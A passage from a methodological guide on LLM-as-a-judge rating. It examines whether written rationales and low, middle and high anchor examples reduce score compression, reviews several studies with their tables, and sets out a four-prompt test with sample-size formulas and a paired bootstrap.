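| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

The written feedback made no difference when the prompt contained criteria and helped most when the prompt contained neither criteria nor a reference answer. Perhaps GPT-4o used the feedback to work out standards that the prompt had not supplied. If so, the feedback was a poor substitute for stated criteria. Adding criteria to the prompt that had neither raised the correlation by 0.219, while adding feedback raised it by 0.065.

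Feedback also made repeated scores more alike when the criteria were missing. When the rater had only a reference answer, agreement among its five scores (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.818 to 0.909. Choi and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning made ratings of chatbot replies more stable across differently worded prompts. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that scores are less compressed, because a rater that gives every item an 8 is also perfectly stable.

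### A narrower distribution for each item

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined how writing an explanation first affects the probabilities a model assigns to each possible score. They used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The models scored each response on its own from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. A pair counted as right if the preferred response scored higher and as half right if the two tied. Wang and colleagues compared the responses both by their most likely score and by their expected score, the mean of the distribution.

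| | GPT-4o, explanation first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 8B, explanation first | Llama 3.1 8B, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation for one item (scale converted to 0–1) | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Accuracy, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, mean score | 87.4% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |

For GPT-4o, the explanation cut the standard deviation from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. It had little effect on accuracy, which rose by 1.1 percentage points using the most likely score and fell by 0.6 using the mean. On MT-Bench, another set of human preferences, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with an explanation by both methods (81.9 against 80.5 per cent using the most likely score, and 83.6 against 83.2 using the mean).

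The totals combine larger effects that partly cancel out. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.7 to 95.8 per cent with the most likely score, but lowered it on a deliberately difficult set of chats from 79.8 to 75.2 per cent with the mean score. The three smaller models lost more on RewardBench as a whole, between 6.6 and 10.6 points with the mean score. Scoring without an explanation is therefore worth trying for anyone who uses a small model and can read its token probabilities.

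Ties account for most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the mean was higher for the right response 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent credited for a tie. This adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points, nearly all of the rise from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent. A finer scale did not prevent ties, as the most likely scores still tied in 20 per cent of pairs on a scale of 1 to 99. An explanation removes some of the information the mean relies on, because it can leave nearly all the probability on one score, such as 8, and the mean then changes little whether the rest is on 7 or 9.

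The standard deviations in the table describe the distribution for one item, not the spread across items. The two essays from the first section both got a printed 8. The next table shows two invented outcomes for them after the model has written a rationale.

| | Expected score, A | Expected score, B | Gap | Standard deviation for one essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 7.80 | 8.35 | 0.55 | About 0.6 |
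| Rationales name A's faults and B's strengths | 7.05 | 8.95 | 1.90 | About 0.2 |
| Both rationales say "good, with minor flaws" | 7.95 | 8.05 | 0.10 | About 0.2 |

Both outcomes have equally narrow distributions, but the gap between the essays more than triples in one and almost disappears in the other. Testing whether rationales reduce compression therefore requires directly comparing the spread across items and the rank agreement with and without them.

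There is a further reason not to read too much into the drop from 0.103 to 0.039. Wang and colleagues had the model write one explanation, its most probable one word by word, and measured the distribution after it. Another explanation might have led to a different score. The full variance for an item has two parts:

Var(s | x) = E[Var(s | x, r)] + Var(E[s | x, r])

When GPT-4 writes a rationale before rating, the variance of its ratings is the variance that remains after a given rationale plus the variance between rationales in the average rating. Suppose half of the possible rationales for an essay mention a contradiction and lead to a 6 on average, while the rest miss it and lead to an 8. If the standard deviation after any one rationale is 0.3, the overall standard deviation is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.04. The model looks certain after either rationale because the 0.3 leaves out the variation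 between rationales.

The remedy is to sample several rationales and average their scores. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test with the full prompt, a single score given after written feedback at temperature 0 correlated at 0.635 with human scores, and the average of five sampled runs correlated at 0.666. Without feedback, averaging raised the correlation by about as much, from 0.636 to 0.664, and used far fewer tokens.

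### Reasons for a score already settled

A rationale can also justify a score that the model would have given anyway, which makes the score look carefully assessed without changing it. This always happens when the model gives the score first. It can also happen when the score comes last, because the model may be likely to give a high score from the start and write praise that fits it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether explanations follow the text or irrelevant cues. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The prompt labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, and the researchers changed the labels without changing the text.

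Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of asking for reasons. In the simplest, the model gave a verdict and then explained it. In the second, they told the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the strictest, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the model first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations or references to exact passages. It could not change these notes afterwards, and it had to score the summaries from them alone.

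When the researchers reversed the labels after a first verdict, the models changed that verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases with the simple prompt, 76 to 82 per cent with the list of criteria, and 5 to 22 per cent with locked notes. Locked notes also led the models to call more pairs a tie, which could explain part of this drop, since a model that rates two texts as equal has less reason to switch. Ties can't explain all of it, because the list of criteria also produced many of them when there were no labels (71 to 84 per cent of pairs, against 82 to 94 per cent with locked notes).

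When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the probability of a verdict for that summary rose by 9 to 14 percentage points with the list of criteria, 4 to 11 with the simple prompt, and at most 2 with locked notes. The list may have done worst because a heading such as "completeness" can lead the model to count length as a merit. Structure alone is evidently not enough to prevent this, and the quotations, the lock, or both seem to have reduced the effect of padding.

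In some models, the explanations followed the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43 per cent of Mistral's explanations resembled a description of the favoured label more than a description of the other one, but the share was 10 per cent or less in three of the five models. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the wording changed a great deal, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance that large means two explanations of the same verdict had nearly opposite meanings, which is hard to believe, so this figure deserves little weight.

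The study supports the objection for small models that compare pairs under misleading labels. It has no confidence intervals, and it does not show how GPT-4 behaves when scoring one essay at a time. A rater could also resist the labels without being accurate, for example by declaring every pair a tie.

A user can test the reasons given for a single rating by editing the essay. If the main reason given for a 5 is a contradiction about bus drivers, the user can correct the contradiction, leave the rest of the essay alone and have the model score it again several times. The average should rise. If it stays at 5 and the new rationales give a different main fault, the original reason probably had little to do with the score. The user can also run the test in reverse, by adding a serious fault to an essay with a good score.

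### Models that already reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. The model may therefore have chosen a score before it starts the requested rationale, so whether the rationale comes before or after the score matters less than it did for GPT-4.

This built-in reasoning can make a rater much more accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning, on RewardBench, where the models chose between two responses instead of scoring them. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter version improved from 60.1 to 78.8 per cent on difficult chats and from 77.1 to 96.1 per cent on reasoning problems, using less than three times the computation. On safety questions, reasoning raised it only from 84.2 to 87.7 per cent, while a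 rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3. As with GPT-4o, clear criteria sometimes helped more than reasoning. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50 per cent on difficult chats and safety even with reasoning.

More reasoning does not necessarily help a model that already reasons. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Setting the reasoning effort to low instead of medium changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and had no significant effect on leniency, measured as the share of a model's errors in which it marked a wrong answer as correct.

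The task left little room for improvement, because the models saw the correct answer to each question and were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average. For most items, the study also treated the models' own near-unanimous verdict as correct. A person settled the 47 items that divided the models most, and on these the change in effort altered 13.5 per cent of the verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. The extra reasoning evidently changed which mistakes the models made on those items without reducing the number. Extra reasoning could help more with rating an essay from 1 to 10, which has no answer key.

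*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the required explanation from its prompts and measured how often a model's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons of the same answers. Agreement generally fell on easier items, even for many strong models. On harder items, the weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. Asking for an explanation may therefore matter less for the strongest models, although the test measured consistency, not agreement with people.

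If a model already reasons before it scores, the content of the request probably matters more than its position. An instruction to quote the worst passage is in the prompt from the start, so it can direct the model's reasoning to that passage before the model chooses a score. Asking only "explain your score" gives no such direction, and the user pays for extra text that may only repeat the model's earlier reasoning.

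## Giving low, middle and high anchor examples

Anchor examples take more preparation than a rationale, because people first have to score some items and the user then has to choose among them.

### Choosing and arranging the anchors

Human raters should score a sample of items from the same source as the ones the model will rate. The model's own scores are a poor substitute because they may already contain the compression that the anchors are meant to correct. Scoring a few dozen more items than the prompt needs is useful, since the extras can serve as a test set or be used to rescale the model's scores.

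Ideally, two or more people score each item independently, and the user picks anchors they agree on, because a single person's extreme scores are often partly error. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of learners' essays, about half the variance in a single person's scores was error. With that much error, anchors labelled 2 and 10 will on average differ in quality by only half as much as their labels suggest.

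The test set must not include the anchors, because the model could copy their scores from the prompt. It must also exclude near copies, such as an earlier draft of the same essay.

The anchors should cover the range of quality that occurs in practice. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used essays at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. An anchor far worse than any real item could inflate the ratings, since every real item looks good next to it. On a 10-point scale, anchors that deserve a 3, a 6 and a 9 leave room for better and worse items. A small trial in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* also favoured labels away from the ends of the scale. Experts had rated the essays from 1 to 5, but the dataset gives only a low, medium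 or high level for each, so the study had to choose a number for each level. GPT-3.5 agreed best with the experts when the examples were labelled 2, 3 and 4, compared with 1, 3 and 5 or 1.5, 3 and 4.5.

If the model rates several dimensions, each anchor needs a score on each of them. At least one anchor should be strong on one dimension and weak on another. If every anchor were uniformly good or bad, the model would learn to give an essay similar scores on all dimensions (a halo effect). Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, avoided this problem by choosing separate examples for each dimension.

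Three anchors can cover the low, middle and high levels. More would show finer differences, but every call has to include all of them. Yeadon and colleagues' five anchors contained 25 short essays, or roughly 7,500 words per prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues saved space by picking the shortest examples first, and used two or one instead of three when the prompt became too long. But very short anchors may be unlike the items the model has to rate. It helps if the good anchors are no longer than the bad ones, because otherwise the model might treat length as a merit.

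The order of the anchors can shift a model's scores, so every item should get the same order. A random order for each item would add error to every comparison between items. A user with the budget for two calls per item can list the anchors from low to high in one call and from high to low in the other, then average the scores.

The last choice is whether to explain each anchor's score. A score alone doesn't show whether an essay got a 3 for its contradictions or its spelling. But if the prompt gives a reason, the model may look for that fault in every essay or copy the wording into its own rationales. The main tests of anchors used scores without reasons, so it is unclear which risk is greater. A short reason seems most useful when the fault is easy to miss.

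### Anchor examples and level descriptions

This prompt asks for ratings of short paragraphs and contains three anchors:

> Rate the coherence of the last paragraph below from 1 to 10. A paragraph is coherent if its sentences support one argument. The three examples are by other pupils, and two teachers agreed on their scores. Use them to judge how good a paragraph must be for each score. You may also give scores other than 3, 6 and 9.
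>
> Score 3: "School should start later. My brother plays football on Fridays and gets home at six. Buses are expensive, so the timetable should stay as it is."
>
> Score 6: "School should start later because many pupils are tired in the morning, and tired pupils learn less. Lunch should also be longer, with better food."
>
> Score 9: "School should start later because tired pupils learn less. The buses already run until ten, so the change would cost little and could begin next term."
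>
> Paragraph to rate: (the paragraph)
>
> Write only the score.

A level description states in a sentence the standard that an anchor example illustrates, such as "6: mostly coherent, with a minor digression". The description is shorter and isn't tied to one topic. But "mostly" and "minor" are vague, and a model that finds nearly every essay mostly coherent will give nearly all of them a 6. An anchor shows how large a digression can be and still count as minor. However, it also has a topic, a style and a length, and the model may respond to those instead of to its coherence.

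Longer written instructions don't reliably help. In Lundgren's 2024 test with the Swedish essays, adding grading criteria hardly changed the correlation between GPT-4's grades and the teachers'. Criteria helped much more in Yamauchi and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, where people had written them for the task. This may be because those criteria gave the model something specific to look for.

Anchors can widen the range of scores without improving the ranking. For instance, rater B from the earlier invented example could be given anchors scored 3, 6 and 9, match each item to the most similar anchor and copy its score.

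| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Rater B without anchors | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Rater B with anchors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The spread ratio rises from 0.34 to 1.02, and the average distance from the human scores falls from 2.4 points to 0.6. But the same seven pairs are tied, and every other pair is in the same order as before. The anchors would help someone comparing the scores with a pass mark, but not someone picking the best three items.

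### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Yancey and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate short essays by language learners. According to *The Impact of Example Selection*, the ratings were better when the prompt included scored examples, and GPT-4's were nearly as good as an expert's.

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on school students' essays, using prompts with and without examples. Both models' scores were generally lower than the human raters' and correlated weakly with them, so the test provides little evidence about scores that bunch near the top.

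The most systematic early test is *The Impact of Example Selection*, which used 117 prompts with one, two or three example essays. The prompts covered every sequence of low, medium and high examples, with three different sets of essays for each sequence. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 rated 72 essays by language learners using each of these prompts, plus one with no examples. The correct rating was low for a third of the 72 essays, medium for a third and high for a third.

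The choice of examples affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. Two of the three GPT-3.5 versions agreed more closely with the experts under most prompts with examples than under the prompt without them. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed most closely when it saw no examples. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest average agreement of all six models, and its agreement varied the least from prompt to prompt.

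GPT-3.5's scores moved towards the score of the last example. The study's regression coefficients imply that ending the set of examples with a low one instead of a high one lowered GPT-3.5's scores by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale, with the number of examples at each level held constant. For GPT-4, the difference was less than 0.1 points in either direction.

A shift like this can look like better judgement. When the last example was a low one, agreement with the experts improved for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored too high without examples, but got worse for the November version, which scored too low. The measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, rewards scores that are close to the experts' as well as a similar ranking, so an example can raise it just by moving the model's average toward the experts' average.

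The scores and order of the examples explained about half of the variation in agreement for one model and less than 40 per cent for the others. Some of the rest is probably chance, since there were only 72 essays, but the content of the examples may matter too. It is therefore worth trying more than one set of anchors before deciding whether anchors work.

### Physics essays at Durham University

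Yeadon and colleagues studied newer models and measured ranking separately from the size of the errors. Five people marked 60 scripts for a physics course at Durham University, giving marks out of 100 in steps of five. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words. People had written some of the essays and AI models the others. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 then marked the scripts, without giving explanations, under three conditions. The first prompt gave no guidance on content, the second included the human markers' marking scheme, and the third included both the scheme and five scored scripts as anchors. The other 55 scripts served as the test set.

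In the table, the mean and standard deviation describe the marks of all five models together. The error and rank correlation compare the average of the five models' marks with the average of the five human marks. In the row for human markers, these two figures compare one person with another.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.054 |
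| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.088 |
| Models, marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.044 |
| Models, scheme and five anchors | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.034 |

Without anchors, the models' marks were too low and too varied, the opposite of the usual complaint that ratings bunch near the top. The marking scheme made little difference. The anchors brought the average close to the human one and made the marks less varied than a single human marker's. The error fell by three quarters, but the rank correlation stayed near zero, both overall and for each model, and every confidence interval included zero.

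Part of the original variation arose because some models marked more severely than others. Without guidance, the five models' average errors ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok to 25.1 for Gemini. With anchors, they ranged from 3.0 to 5.9. The drop in the standard deviation from 11.0 to 4.3 is therefore partly due to the models' average marks moving closer together, and does not show how much each model's own marks narrowed.

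The small error is less impressive than it looks. Averaging the marks of five people who hardly agree produces very similar averages for all the scripts:

standard deviation of the averages ≈ 6.1 × √((1 + 4 × 0.054) / 5) ≈ 3.0

If these averages are roughly normally distributed, a rater that gave every script a 66 would be off by about 2.4 marks on average. This error is smaller than any of the models achieved with anchors, alone or together. Yeadon and colleagues likewise conclude that the anchors helped the models match the distribution of the human marks but did not help them judge the essays better.

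However, this test could hardly have detected good judgement. The average correlation between two human markers was only 0.054. The reliability of the five-marker average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result for averages of equally accurate raters:

reliability = 5 × 0.054 / (1 + 4 × 0.054) ≈ 0.22

Even a perfect rater would therefore correlate at only about √0.22 = 0.47 with the human average. A rater whose marks correlated at 0.5 with true quality, a respectable figure for an essay, would reach about 0.24. The confidence interval for the anchored models' average runs from −0.22 to 0.28, which excludes 0.47 but includes both 0.24 and zero. The result is therefore evidence against a nearly perfect rater, but it is consistent with either a fairly good one or a useless one.

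The anchors had the same problem. With a standard deviation of 3.0, the scripts at the 5th and 95th percentiles would have had average marks of about 61 and 71. At a reliability of 0.22, only about two marks of that ten-mark gap would reflect a real difference in quality. The models were thus given five scripts of nearly equal merit with marks in a narrow band, so it is not surprising that their own ratings were also close together. Anyone using anchors to improve a ranking should first check that human raters agree on it.

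The models did much better on another task in the study, on which people did agree. Three of the models marked 1,400 plots from a laboratory course from 0 to 5, with a short description of the scale but no anchors. Their rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91. Their marks were compressed, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points for the total mark, compared with 21.8 for the human markers. Anchors might usefully widen the scores on this kind of task, but Yeadon and colleagues did not try them here.

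### Can anchors improve discrimination?

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* measured how anchors affect the choice between better and worse responses. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of about 1,750 prompts from 1 to 10, after a short explanation. Its choice counted as correct only if the right response scored higher than all three others. The anchor was a correct response to a different prompt (high), an incorrect one (low), or one of each. A fourth version used an anchor from another category, such as a mathematics answer for a question about safety.

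| Anchor | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high, one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call per response, every kind of anchor did slightly better than none, but the margin of error is about 2 points. Showing a range of quality was no better than showing one bad response. Anchors had no advantage when eight calls were averaged. According to the study, this is because anchors mainly reduce random variation, which averaging removes anyway.

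The small gain may not reflect better judgement. Without anchors, 20.4 per cent of the choices ended in a tie, and ties counted as wrong. If an anchor had broken a fifth of those ties at random, and each tie was between the right response and one other, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points.

The test may have understated the benefit of anchors for two reasons. The anchors' scores came from GPT-5.4 itself, so they gave it no information about human standards. The test also compared only responses to the same prompt, although the anchors were meant to make scores consistent across prompts. The test is good evidence that anchors scored by the model itself add little when the aim is to pick the best of several responses, but it is weaker evidence about using human-scored anchors to rate essays on a common scale.

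A one-sentence criterion, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid, helped more than any anchor. It raised accuracy to 74.7 per cent with one call and 83.6 per cent with eight. Adding a low anchor to the criterion brought no further gain with eight calls, where accuracy was 82.6 per cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues used human-scored anchors and found a larger effect. Three open-weight models rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, giving each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The anchors were up to three answers to other questions, chosen to cover different scores. The table gives the correlation with the human scores across all four dimensions.

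| Model | No anchors | Up to three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters) | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Aya Expanse (32 billion) | 0.011 | 0.019 |

The average spread ratio nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62, and the average correlation rose from 0.081 to 0.122. In both studies the anchors moved the spread towards the human level, but they widened it for these scores, which were compressed at the start, and narrowed it for the physics marks. The ranking also improved here, at least for two of the models, although a correlation of 0.184 is still very low. Noise in the human scores may be partly responsible, but the dataset does not identify individual annotators, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed.

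With ordinary anchors, the scores for completeness stayed about as accurate as before. Only two more elaborate methods improved all four dimensions, and Mukherjee and colleagues tried both on Sarvam-M alone. One trained the model on prompts that already contained human-scored examples. The other first trained it on human preferences and then put two or three examples in the prompt. The better version of the second method reached an overall correlation of 0.184, the same as Sarvam-M with ordinary anchors and without the extra training. Improvement on all four dimensions in a trained Sarvam-M does not show that anchors in a prompt would do the same for GPT-4.

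Training without anchors raised the average spread ratio to 1.07, slightly more than the human spread, but raised the average correlation only to 0.129. Anchors achieved nearly the same correlation with a much smaller increase in spread, so comparing the two methods by spread alone would strongly favor training.

### Anchoring effects from scores in the prompt

Anchors should influence the scores, since a rater that has been too generous should score lower after seeing an example of a 6. This influence is an anchoring effect when the example's score itself affects the rating, regardless of what the example contains. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began to study such effects after a problem with a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the rating prompt, the scores of unrelated responses changed.

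They then tested five models on two sets of responses, using a scale of 1 to 5. Each prompt included a reference answer to the same question with its score. This differs from an ordinary anchor, which is usually a response to another question or another student's essay. The reference answers that deserved a 5 came with the datasets. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new answers and checked each other's.

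When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the response a similar score, even though the prompt required them to write a detailed rationale first. A reference answer with a score of 5 didn't have this effect and led to the most accurate scores, or close to it. It still changed 35 to 49 per cent of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. A large change therefore doesn't necessarily make the scores worse, and only a comparison with human scores can show whether they are better.

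Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark reference answers. That advice suits questions with a known good answer, where the reference shows the model what a correct response contains. It is harder to apply to essays, because one excellent example does not show what a 3 looks like. Using several anchors with different scores might reduce the influence of any one score, but Li and colleagues tested only one reference answer at a time.

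A wrong reference solution can make a model's marks much less accurate. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. Including a correct solution in the prompt reduced the average error of the models' combined marks from 12.7 to 8.3 per cent of the available marks. Including a solution with a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong sign, raised it to 31.6 per cent. The rank correlation with the human marks changed less, from 0.849 without a solution to 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the false one. A badly scored anchor could have a similar effect, which is another reason to use anchors whose scores several people agree on.

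Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of showing a model a score without an example. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. The average score fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

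For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so this was not quite a pull towards a number. The model may have treated any low score as a sign that an earlier reviewer had rejected the text, which would be useful information if true. For a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment does not show whether a high one would push scores up.

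Telling the model to ignore the information did not reliably help. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion first. The warning did work when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. An earlier wrong label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and had no average effect with it.

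It is safer to keep scores out of the prompt unless they belong to chosen anchors. If a user asks for ratings of fifty essays in one conversation, the early scores stay in the context and act as unchecked anchors for the later ones. Rating each essay in a new call, with the same anchors every time, avoids this. Scores can still cluster at the anchors' labels. If those labels are 3, 6 and 9, peaks at exactly those scores may mean the model is copying the labels instead of using the scores in between.

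## Testing the two remedies on your own items

The effects of rationales and anchor examples varied so much across studies that nobody can predict what either will do to a new set of ratings. A small experiment can measure those effects, provided it tests each remedy alone and both together.

### The four-prompt test

The user writes four versions of the rating prompt. One has neither remedy, one asks for a rationale before the score, one includes anchor examples, and one does both. The scale, criteria, model and reasoning setting stay the same. The model rates the same items with every version, so the user leaves the anchor examples out of the test set, even for the two prompts that don't contain them. At least two people also score each item independently.

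A user who rewrites a prompt after seeing its results needs new items for the next comparison. The prompt that did best on the test items usually looks better than it is, because part of its success was luck with that sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise advises tuning a rater on data separate from the human-scored items in the final analysis.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* describes two problems with such comparisons. Content filters refused different items depending on the prompt, so the study repeated its main comparisons on the 1,710 items scored under all the main prompts. GPT-5.4's scores also varied between calls at temperature 0. Averaging eight calls at that setting raised accuracy from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent, which could not happen if every call gave the same score. Each prompt should therefore get the same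 number of calls, preferably the number the user will make in practice.

Suppose that 60 essays have human scores with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the test gives these invented results:

| Prompt | Spread ratio | Average distance from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| Rationale only | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| Anchors only | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
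| Both | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.60 |

The rationale raises the correlation by 0.08 without anchors and by 0.09 with them. The anchors raise it by 0.01 without a rationale and by 0.02 with one, but they account for most of the improvement in the spread and the average error. A user who had tried only the prompt with both remedies would have seen every measure improve and might have credited the anchors with all of it.

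The four prompts also show whether the remedies help or hinder each other:

interaction = both − rationale only − anchors only + neither

Here, the interaction between the two remedies is 0.60 − 0.58 − 0.51 + 0.50 = 0.01. This estimate is about twice as uncertain as the average effect of a single remedy, so a small test can rarely show that the two remedies strengthen each other.

### What each result means

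If both the spread and the rank agreement increase, the remedy has made the model better at telling good items from bad, and its scores are farther apart. Better rank agreement is valuable even if the spread barely changes, as with the rationale in the table, because a user can stretch scores that are in the right order.

If only the spread increases, the remedy has changed how the model uses the scale. When Son and colleagues changed the prompts for two GPT-OSS models, the scores similarly shifted but the solutions stayed in almost the same order. If the scores also move further from the human scores, the added spread is probably noise.

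If a remedy reduces the average error but leaves rank agreement unchanged, it has moved the scores closer to the human scale, which helps when you apply a pass mark but not when you rank items. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 methods for adjusting a model's scores significantly reduced the error, while the median Spearman correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494.

Rangel and Davalos (2026) point out in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* that leniency and compression can look the same in a single measure of agreement. For example, suppose two raters order all the items perfectly, but one adds 0.71 standard deviations to every score and the other halves every item's distance from the average. Both have a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80, but subtracting a constant corrects only the lenient rater's scores.

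The difference between the two averages can be even more misleading. Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Kimi-K2.6 was off by 0.01 points on average, yet its scores were compressed like those of the other models. Essays that people scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the 18 models, and essays that people scored 1 received 2.15. These errors cancel out in the overall average, so the test also needs a spread ratio and a rank correlation for every prompt.

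If a remedy makes no clear difference, it may be useless or the test may be too small to detect its effect. If the interval for the change in correlation is −0.02 to 0.03, any gain is probably too small to justify the remedy, and the user can drop it. If the interval is −0.15 to 0.20, the test was too small to show whether the remedy helps.

### How many items the test needs

The uncertainty of a correlation follows from a standard formula, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give for three kinds of correlation. The limits of the 95 per cent interval are

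tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × c / √(n − b))

where r is the correlation and n the number of items. For Pearson's correlation, c is 1 and b is 3. With r = 0.50 and 60 items, arctanh(r) is 0.549 and the margin is 1.96 / √57 = 0.260. The interval therefore runs from tanh(0.289) = 0.28 to tanh(0.809) = 0.67. For Spearman's correlation, c is √(1 + r²/2), and the interval is slightly wider, from 0.27 to 0.68.

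A remedy that raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.60 would be well worth having, but a test that used a different sample of 60 items for each prompt would have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

Using the same items for every prompt helps because much of the error is then shared. If someone gave a weak essay a 9 by mistake, that score lowers the correlation under both prompts, and most of its effect cancels out in the difference. For large samples of normally distributed scores, the variance of the difference between two correlations is roughly

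[(1 − r₁²)² + (1 − r₂²)² − 2k] / n

k = r₁₂(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²)

r₁ and r₂ are the two prompts' correlations with the human scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the model's scores under the two prompts. For separate samples, k is zero. The table applies the formula to a rise in correlation with the human scores from 0.50 to 0.60.

| Design | 95% interval for the gain, 60 items per prompt | Items per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it |
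|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | −0.15 to 0.35 | About 760 |
| Same items, r₁₂ = 0.8 | −0.03 to 0.23 | About 215 |
| Same items, r₁₂ = 0.9 | 0.00 to 0.20 | About 115 |

A test with sixty shared items can therefore detect a large improvement but can't rule out a moderate one. About 100 to 200 items would be a better target for most users. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many items.

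Compressed scores with many ties are far from normally distributed, so these figures are for planning. For the analysis itself, paired resampling (a paired bootstrap) is safer:

1. Draw 60 items at random from the 60 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every item drawn, keep its human scores and its scores from all four prompts together.
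3. Calculate each prompt's measures on this new sample, and the differences between prompts.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

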